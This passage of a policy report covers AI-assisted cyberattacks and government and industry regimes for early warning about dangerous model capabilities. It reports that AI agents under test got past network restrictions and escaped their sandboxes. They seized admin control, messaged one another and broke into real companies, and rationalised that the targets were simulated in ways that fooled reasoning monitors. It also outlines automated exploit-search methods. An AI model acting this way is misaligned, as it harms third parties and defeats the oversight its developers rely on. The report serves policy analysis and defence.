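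The best evidence of a new ability concerns previously unknown software flaws. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first case in which Google had caught an attacker with an exploit for such a flaw and believed AI had helped develop the exploit. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a broader shift towards "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers. Anthropic then reported that a Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, had set AI agents to look for flaws around the clock. One of the group's projects produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in one month, and the group confirmed several other flaws in a major security product in its own lab.

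State agencies and specialist firms have found flaws like these for decades, so these attackers have gained an ability that others already had. The students already had some experience, since one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The case is better evidence that models make people with some training more capable than that they turn novices into experts.

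It is also hard to say how much of this the models made possible. In its report, Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean its investigators' judgement of how far AI increased an attacker's speed, scale and depth. Unlike the biology trials, the report has no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of these break-ins would have happened without AI.

The 2026 reports mostly describe familiar crimes committed faster and by fewer people. The main exception is the search for new flaws. The added speed still matters to defenders, because an intruder who needs three hours may finish before anyone reads the first alert.

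Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, in these cases, except for one attempt to copy a model illicitly. Their safeguards may have worked, but Fable was on sale for less than three months of the period, few organisations had Mythos, and Anthropic could count only the misuse it noticed. In the other cases, the attackers used Anthropic's less capable models, so restricting only the strongest ones would not have stopped them.

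### When models under test broke into real systems

Companies that monitor only their customers can miss what their own models do in testing. Developers run hacking tests with the usual safeguards off and rely on a sealed environment to keep the model away from real systems. In 2026 several companies learned that their test environments had not been sealed.

OpenAI's case was the most serious, and the company had many chances to stop it. The dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published afterwards:

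- 8 May: An AI agent in a training run tries to get past its network restrictions and fails.
- 26 May: Other agents have reached the internet by this date, and at around the same time an internal team notices some unauthorised access.
- 27 June: A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff on call trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop.
- 5 July: Responders find that agents have gained administrator-level control of an internal service. They take it offline.
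- 7 July: OpenAI restarts its hacking tests.
- 8 July: Agents reach the internet again.
- 11–13 July: Agents break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI therefore had an alert two weeks before the break-in and proof of a serious compromise six days before it. But the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know that agents were leaving messages for one another, or how much that mattered. The warning did not reach the right people even within one company. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it could have responded faster to some of the early signs.

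Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that its AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion. The company had told the police but did not know whose model was behind the attack. OpenAI spotted suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July.

The dual-use problem also affected Hugging Face's analysis of the attack. The company gave its log of more than 17,000 events to leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. It did not fault the commercial models for having safeguards, but it advised other defenders to have a model they can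 run themselves ready before an attack.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which built the tests. The models broke into three real organisations. The two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins.

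That search missed a fourth incident, which had happened in January. Anthropic found it in August while collecting records for an independent investigation that METR was preparing.

| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | Who heard privately | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models enter Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI on 19 July | Police, from Hugging Face; Hugging Face, from OpenAI on 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July |
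| Three Anthropic incidents | April onwards | Anthropic, by 24 July | Irregular and the victims, from 27 July | 30 July |
| Fourth Anthropic incident | January | Anthropic, in August | The affected parties | 9 September |

Meta and Google have confirmed similar cases. CNN reported Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) that Google's model had entered three companies' systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in a test where the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

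Anthropic also corrected its first explanation of the incidents. In July it attributed them mainly to the faulty test setup, because the models' written reasoning described the real internet as part of a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that block harmful actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

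These incidents also provide evidence of the models' abilities that AISI's tests could not, because its test networks were undefended. Hugging Face had a working detection system, and the agents still reached its production servers before it could stop them. The Anthropic victims were easier targets, and the models got in by basic methods. The incidents don't show what an ordinary customer could do, since both companies believe the safeguards on their public models would have caught the behaviour.

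### How companies warn one another

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about dangers specific to frontier AI. The Forum's director, Meserole (2026), lists the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* divides what they may share into vulnerabilities, such as a new jailbreak; threats, such as signs that someone is trying to gain unauthorised access to a model; and "capabilities of concern", such as offensive hacking or help with biological weapons. Information about capabilities of concern comes closest to early warning, because the other members can check their own models for them.

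Little is known about how members use the agreement. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* said that members had shared information of all these kinds, including collections of jailbreaks, and that the legal arrangements protected trade secrets and complied with competition law. It did not report how many warnings members had exchanged, how quickly, or whether any had changed a decision about a model. The most specific public example concerns the companies' own property. *Frontier Model Forum*, an online commentary that cites Bloomberg, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum in April 2026 to share ways of detecting Chinese attempts to copy their models.

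No Chinese developer belongs to the Forum, although Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. Its members may also brief governments voluntarily. In May, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer legal protection for companies that share information.

The best-documented warning of 2026 reached other companies through a public announcement. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and within another day found three incidents that had gone unnoticed for up to three months. A confidential message might have had the same effect, but the announcement also reached testing firms, possible victims and developers outside the Forum.

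### What companies cannot or do not report

Companies decide what to publish and when, except for incidents they must report by law. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies were demanding more detail and that OpenAI had not said when it would provide it. The full report came out on 26 August, along with two independent ones, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything. Threat reports are also selective. Anthropic states that it chose its most notable and novel cases, so readers cannot calculate from them how common any kind of misuse is.

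Companies also do not know how much misuse they miss, but they could make a rough estimate from outside tips. Suppose victims, police and other companies tell a developer about 20 operations, and its own monitoring had already flagged 10 of them. If those 20 are typical, monitoring catches about half of all operations, so if the developer has caught 100 by itself, it has probably missed about 100 more. The operations that outsiders notice are probably easier to catch than most, so the true number missed would be higher. Even a rough figure would help governments interpret the threat reports, because without it a rise in reported cases could mean either more misuse or better detection.

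Threat reports also miss most attacks made with downloaded open-weight models, which leave no records with any AI company. The victim may have logs, but these may not identify the model. Hugging Face could reconstruct thousands of the intruder's actions but could not tell which model had produced them. Stricter monitoring of closed models may also drive careful attackers to open-weight ones. Reported cases would then fall while the danger stayed the same.

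Wider monitoring would catch more misuse, but it would also reduce the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its own tests and training. The first automated stage flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, for closer examination by Claude. The search found no further incidents as serious as the four already known, which together involved seven runs. A similar search of customers' conversations would subject millions of innocent ones to closer inspection, including some that contain legal advice, medical questions or trade secrets.

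Large businesses have been able to negotiate over how their data is stored. Anthropic designed its customer-held storage with more than 100 of them, including every American bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system. Users of its consumer plans were not given that choice, and Anthropic still stores their conversations.

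## What the agreements and laws require

Governments learn what companies know about their models through voluntary agreements and compulsory reporting laws. An agreement can give officials access to a model before its release, while most deadlines in the reporting laws start only after something has gone wrong.

### Access by agreement

By May 2026 CAISI had announced testing agreements with five companies: Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and later Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The first two agreements gave CAISI's predecessor access to each major new model before and after its public release. The Congressional Research Service noted that they did not provide for public reporting of the tests and did not include every frontier developer. CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. According to NIST, the agreements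 now support testing in classified environments.

Classified testing lets specialists use secret knowledge to judge a model's answers. Staff from other agencies can join the tests and send comments through the TRAINS taskforce, so a finding can reach the NSA or an Energy Department laboratory while the company is still preparing the release. CAISI can also keep testing after release, which would help it notice a change like the one AISI found in a later version of Mythos Preview.

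NIST announced no deadline for companies to hand over a model and no power to delay a release. It expects the evaluation results to lead to "voluntary product improvements". NIST reported more than 40 evaluations, which shows that companies do hand over models, often with the safeguards reduced or removed. But it did not say how often an evaluation led a company to change or postpone a release, which would be better evidence of whether the access works.

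AISI's access is similar. It is not a regulator and relies on companies' consent. It can test models without their usual safeguards, as it did with the American models in the Kimi K3 comparison. The two institutes differ mainly in what they publish. AISI has published detailed results for named American models, sometimes within weeks of receiving them. In June 2026 Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out the new executive order. CAISI published two assessments the following month, but both were of Chinese models. An American software maintainer with no government contacts probably learned more about American models from the British institute than from CAISI.

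An advantage of voluntary agreements over legal requirements is that a company that trusts the testers may give them an unfinished model and answer questions about it. That kind of help would be hard to specify in a law. But the company will provide it only as long as it finds doing so worthwhile.

### Executive Order 14409

The June 2026 order adds a second federal route, for hacking ability only. In the text published by the White House, a model passes through these steps:

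1. Benchmark: the Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified test of hacking ability and choose the level at which a model becomes a covered frontier model.
2. Consultation: a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development reaches that level.
3. Designation: the director of the NSA decides, in consultation with the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA.
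4. Government access: the developer can give the government the model for up to 30 days.
5. Trusted partners: the developer and the government together choose organisations that will get the model early, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to "other trusted partners", the defenders most likely to use it. The government's review can therefore use up lead time as well as provide it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) instead describes the 30 days as coming before a model's public release.

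In the earlier lead-time example, attackers gain the ability in week 20 and defenders need 12 weeks to prepare. If the developer submits its model in week 0, the partners receive it about four weeks later and finish in week 16. If the developer submits it in week 5, the partners finish in week 21, one week too late. Without the review, they would have finished in week 17. Officials can avoid this delay by telling software makers about flaws during the 30-day review instead of waiting for the partners to find them.

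"Up to 30 days" is also a maximum, so a developer could comply with the order by giving the government two days of access, which may not be enough for a test that needs careful elicitation.

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret, since developers could train on a published test and its tasks might show attackers which systems officials worry about most. But the law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that developers may not know in advance whether their models qualify, and that the public can't comment on the criteria as it usually can on a federal standard. The order does let officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

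The NSA's knowledge of foreign attackers should help it judge a model, but Ropes & Gray expects some non-American developers to hesitate to send a model to an American signals intelligence agency. This part of the order gives NIST, CAISI's parent, only a consulting role. A company with worrying biology results would have to use its CAISI agreement or contact another agency on its own initiative.

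The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which often install patches late, get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear who would pay for the help, since the order relies on money that Congress has already provided.

### The unpublished framework

The order left the details to a voluntary framework, due by 1 August. A White House official said the government had met the deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). On 4 August, officials went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The companies agreed to the framework, according to Fortune (2026), but the White House did not plan to publish it.

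Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from anonymous sources. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, and that the framework did not clearly define "state of the art". If that is right, whether a model is covered depends partly on how it compares with its rivals. A model that qualifies today could fall outside the definition next year because rivals have overtaken it, even though it would be just as useful to an attacker. The order describes the threshold as a fixed level of hacking ability, which would avoid this problem.

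*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported that the framework leaves out open-weight models. It cited the administration's wish to avoid rules so heavy that the United States would lose the technology race to China, and noted that open models did not yet match the best American ones. But early review matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall published weights. CAISI can still test these models, as it did with Kimi K3, but the framework would not give trusted partners early access to them. On 5 August, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

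Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. It sued on 1 September, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The government first responded with 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that they revealed little beyond the names of two White House technology officials who had taken part in the discussions.

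On 30 October the government sent a list of the records it was withholding. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government argues that disclosing the withheld material could cause "grave damage to national security", and that parts of it are confidential commercial information or legal advice. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these arguments.

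The list includes 28 messages, nearly all of them emails, that tell AI companies which trusted partners the government has cleared to use a covered model before release. The first dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were approving partners before they had settled the rules. The government also says that the names come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted, which suggests that the partners are mostly existing customers of the AI companies. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software but buys nothing from those companies could easily be left out.

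In October Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to see it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a great deal to AISI. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner, and Britain did not answer its questions (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). If none qualifies, AISI might receive American models later than it did in the spring, leaving Britain's defenders less time. AISI's long series of comparable results would also be less useful to the Americans, because it would lack the newest models.

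Officials have a much stronger case for keeping the tests secret than for keeping the procedure secret. They could tell companies how to submit a model, how partners are chosen and how to contest a decision without revealing any benchmark tasks. Semafor reported concern in the industry that firms left out of the briefings might not take part because they knew too little about the scheme. Losing developers for that reason would be a serious problem for a voluntary system, which cannot require them to join.

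### Is it really voluntary?

Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing AI models. Just Security argued that the president could not have created one through the order, because it invokes no law that would allow it, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt.

Conner nevertheless calls the result a licensing system in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which he wrote for the Center for American Progress in August, relies mainly on events in June. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. Two weeks later OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, released it only to a small group of partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch.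 On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release, which followed the next day.

The wider release of GPT-5.6 came 13 days after the limited one. This is strong evidence that a leading developer did not feel free to refuse a government request, but weaker evidence of a general licensing system, because it is one case and the government agreed within two weeks. Just Security's point about the courts is also weaker than it seems, because a court can act only if somebody sues, and a company that will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model has little reason to sue over a 13-day delay.

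In some ways an actual licensing law would be easier on companies, because it would normally give applicants published criteria, reasons for a refusal and a right of appeal. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank usually hostile to AI regulation, told Semafor that the administration seemed headed for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than its predecessor's approach. Conner and Thierer disagree about how much regulation AI needs, so their agreement on this point is more persuasive than either man's view alone.

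Conner also accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but he worries that nobody can check. He gives a hypothetical example in which the government secretly gives one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and denies it to the other. No evidence shows that anything like this has happened, but outsiders couldn't find out if it had, because the partner lists are secret.

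### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The most practical part of the order for defenders is its clearinghouse, Gold Eagle. When it opened in July, the White House (2026) said it was already taking in and ranking software flaws. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure.

Gold Eagle accepts reports of flaws that AI systems have found, checks that the flaws are real, removes duplicates and sends the reports to software makers. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that it does this through VINCE, the existing platform for coordinated vulnerability disclosure that Carnegie Mellon runs and CISA uses. People who find flaws in the traditional way still report them directly to VINCE, and victims of a break-in still use the ordinary channels for reporting incidents.

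If ten companies scan the same free software with similar models, they will find many of the same flaws. Unless the clearinghouse removes duplicates, the maintainer could receive each report ten times. The order also calls for the clearinghouse to coordinate the scanning itself, so that fewer companies repeat the same search.

Even so, AI can find flaws faster than people can fix them. In August CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization". CISA has told federal civilian agencies to deal first with the flaws attackers are most likely to exploit, but its orders generally do not bind private companies.

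Gold Eagle is also narrower than the clearinghouse that Kraprayoon and colleagues proposed in 2024, because it receives the security flaws that models find, not reports about what the models can do. In their example of a half-trained model that can break into critical infrastructure, the company could send Gold Eagle the flaws the model found, and the makers of the affected products could fix them. But the public descriptions of Gold Eagle mention no way to report that such a model exists and that rivals may soon have one too, which is more important than the individual flaws. Biology has no equivalent of Gold Eagle.

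GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* stresses that the system depends on companies being willing to share. Their main legal protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. A month after that date, the government was still citing the act as a reason to withhold records from Protect Democracy. But a company deciding whether to report a new flaw needs to know that the protection covers what it shares from now on. Wiley Rein advised companies that were unsure to look at the terms of participation. Protect Democracy had also requested those terms, but Bot Mutiny found no record described that way on the government's list.

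Ropes & Gray warned that even with the law in force, a court might order companies to hand over the data about flaws that they had shared.

### Reporting laws in California, New York and the European Union

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that the most ambitious state bills on frontier AI had failed, while modest ones that resembled existing company practice had become law. The most important of these laws are in California and New York. Both may be temporary, because President Trump told federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, and the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a single national standard.

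#### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

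- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to produce such behaviour.

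A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could lead to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Only the deception category can require a report before anyone has been hurt.

Two other duties come closer to early warning. Large developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. These internal-use summaries can cover models the public doesn't know about.

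Quarterly reports can come too late, though. In the lead-time example, the developer had to warn defenders by week 8. If reports are 13 weeks apart and the developer discovers the ability at a random point between them, the next report will come in time about three times in five, and only if the office forwards the news at once. The law allows the office to pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but doesn't require the office to warn hospitals or software makers.

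The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the office must publish an annual summary of incidents with the companies' names removed, which should give the first official indication of how often developers report incidents. A large developer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company in that group, the maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue, and a delayed launch could easily cost more.

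#### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Its main improvement is a shorter reporting deadline. A large developer must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

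The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. This is an unusual place for AI safety work, but it may be useful because the department supervises banks and insurers, which are large and valuable targets for hackers. The department has already advised the firms it regulates to consider whether frontier AI means they need to find and fix flaws faster. If it learned that an AI model had a dangerous hacking ability, it could tell thousands of defenders through channels it uses every day.

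#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has the earliest trigger of the three. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The notice can arrive before training ends, when it may reveal little about what the model can do.

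The Act also requires developers of these models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns this into deadlines for a first report:

- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

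Companies that sign the code also give the AI Office a report on each new model, usually by the time they release it. The report describes the model's risks, including those from hacking and from chemical and biological weapons, and explains why the company considers them acceptable. Of all the compulsory or partly compulsory arrangements, this one gives officials the most information about a capability before it has done harm. But the report is designed to show that a release is acceptable, and if it arrives on release day, it gives defenders no time to prepare before the model is out.

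Signing the code is optional, but a company that declines, as Meta did in 2025, must show in another way that it complies with the Act. Officials must keep the information they receive confidential. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

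The Act also covers open-weight models above the threshold when developers offer them in the EU. This entitles European officials to information about some models that the White House framework reportedly leaves out, but they may struggle to get it from a Chinese company that publishes its weights online and has no European office.

### The 2023 rule and the Paris Call

The United States once had a reporting trigger based on computing too. Executive Order 14110 required companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if they used mainly biological sequence data. They also had to describe how they protected the model's weights and share the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed making these reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order.

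None of the American regimes has kept the sensible lower computing threshold for biological models. Specialised biological tools need far less computing than chatbots, so a model like the virus-designing tool in the 2024 proposal would probably fall below the thresholds in California and the EU. It is hard to dispute whether a model has crossed a computing threshold, since the company knows how much computing it used. But a company that learns to train models more efficiently can reach a dangerous ability without crossing the threshold.

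The newest arrangement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, is international and much looser. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Shared alerts could still help, because under the other regimes information mostly goes to one government at a time.

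### Comparing the regimes

| Regime | What triggers it | Deadline | Who receives the information | Penalty | What defenders get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | A new model, before or after release | None announced | CAISI and other agencies; mostly confidential | None | Published findings on some models |
| AISI agreements | A new model, usually before release | None announced | AISI, which publishes many results | None | Detailed public test results |
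| Order 14409 review | Hacking ability above a classified level | Up to 30 days before partners get access | NSA and other agencies; secret | None in the order | Early access, if chosen as partners |
| Gold Eagle | A software flaw found with AI | None announced | Treasury, CISA and Department of War, then software makers | None | Confirmed flaws and patches |
| California SB 53 | A critical incident; also regular risk summaries | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk; every 3 months for summaries | Office of Emergency Services; exempt from public records law | Up to $1 million per violation | Public risk summaries; no direct warning |
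| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | A safety incident | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No direct warning required |
| EU AI Act and code | Training above 10^25 operations; a new model; a serious incident | 2 weeks; by release; 2–15 days | European Commission's AI Office; confidential | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | No direct warning required |
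| 2023 US rule (revoked) | Training above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biology | Quarterly, as proposed | Bureau of Industry and Security | Never settled | Nothing directly |
| Paris Call | A serious incident | None | Other signatories | None | Depends on the signatories |

The Hugging Face break-in of 11–13 July shows how much the deadlines matter. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that its agents controlled an internal service. If all these rules had been in force and had treated that discovery as a reportable incident, OpenAI would have had to report it to New York by 8 July and to the EU by 10 July, both before the break-in. California's deadline would have been 20 July, a week after the break-in ended.

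But a company could reasonably have concluded on 5 July that it didn't have to report the discovery. Nobody had died or been injured, so in California the discovery would have had to fit the category for models that deceive their developers. Lawyers could argue about whether getting around network restrictions during a hacking test is deception. The EU's five-day limit covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which fits better, but the Act mainly concerns models on the European market, and the agents were running in internal tests.

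Even a prompt report would have helped only if the recipient had understood it and acted. OpenAI's own managers had misjudged the danger, and an official reading a short form would have known less than they did. Hugging Face could not have prepared, because nobody knew it would be the target. A regulator could realistically have done no more than ask OpenAI to stop its hacking tests until it had found the cause, and none of these incident-reporting rules requires a regulator to do this.

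## Mythos Preview: a warning shared before release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public because it was unusually good at breaking into software. The company had already briefed US officials. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organisations access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. Kraprayoon and colleagues had imagined a case much like this in 2024, so we can use the dates from that spring to test the lead-time idea.

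### How much time the warning gave

According to Anthropic's system card for the model, staff began using an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. The date of the first warning to the government is less clear. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on 29 March that Anthropic was privately warning top officials, and Fortune (2026) wrote on 10 April that the warnings had begun at least a month earlier.

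The public learned about the model sooner than Anthropic intended, when Fortune (2026) reported on 26 March that the company had left a draft announcement in an unsecured data store. The draft described the model's cybersecurity risks as unprecedented.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Weeks since first internal use |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using an early version | 0 |
| March | Anthropic warns US officials | 5 at most |
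| 26 March | The leak reveals the model | 4 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and Project Glasswing | 6 |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations | 14 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 15 |
| 27 July | Moonshot is due to publish Kimi K3's weights | 22 |

If we count the planned release of Kimi K3 as the date attackers get this capability, the first partners had 16 weeks to prepare and the organisations that joined in June had 8. Defenders in the lead-time example needed 12. But this date is pessimistic, because Kimi K3 could not yet match Mythos Preview reliably. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models of this class in 6 to 12 months, which would have given even the June group enough time.

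The same announcement contained a less helpful signal. Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model. One week later it released Mythos 5, which Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes as a modest improvement on Mythos Preview, and put Fable 5 on general sale. Defenders who had taken the statement to mean a long wait got seven days. (The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models three days after that.)

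### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic's earlier models could find flaws but rarely managed to exploit them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a test using flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the test with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to take over a system remotely, and had a complete exploit the next morning.

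Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, give Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits as one of the main reasons for its limited release. They were most worried about its ability to combine several small exploits into a full attack.

The searches were simple and cheap. Researchers put a program and its source code in a sealed environment and asked the model to find a flaw. The model read the code, guessed where it might fail and ran the program to check. Each copy of the model started from a different file, beginning with those most likely to contain flaws, and a final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines over a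 network.

Carlini and colleagues expect models like this to favour defenders eventually, as earlier tools for automated testing did, because software developers can use them to fix code before shipping it. But they fear attackers might benefit first if AI developers release the models carelessly.

### What the defenders found and fixed

The partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox. An executive quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of 'wave of patches'* said Anthropic's previous model had found 22.

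Mozilla's figure is the most useful of these because it counts fixes. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed in total, but it published figures for its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| Stage, as of 22 May | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws, at any severity | 1,587 |
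| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 reports include some that Anthropic passed on unchecked because maintainers had asked for them. Maintainers had patched 14% of the 530. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws of all severities, or about 6%.

The checks also cast doubt on the headline numbers. In April, Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed. By May, reviewers had confirmed only 62% of the flaws that the model rated high or critical. Anthropic calculated that at that rate, the 6,202 would fall to about 3,900. It gave no comparable figure for the partners' 10,000.

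### Why fixing is slower than finding

Before a maintainer hears about a flaw, Anthropic or an outside security firm has to reproduce it, reassess its severity, check that nobody has already fixed it and write a report. The maintainer then has to design a patch, which has taken two weeks on average for serious flaws, and users have to install it. The model speeds up the search for flaws far more than it speeds up these later steps.

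Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and they were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that fix their own code can move much faster. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

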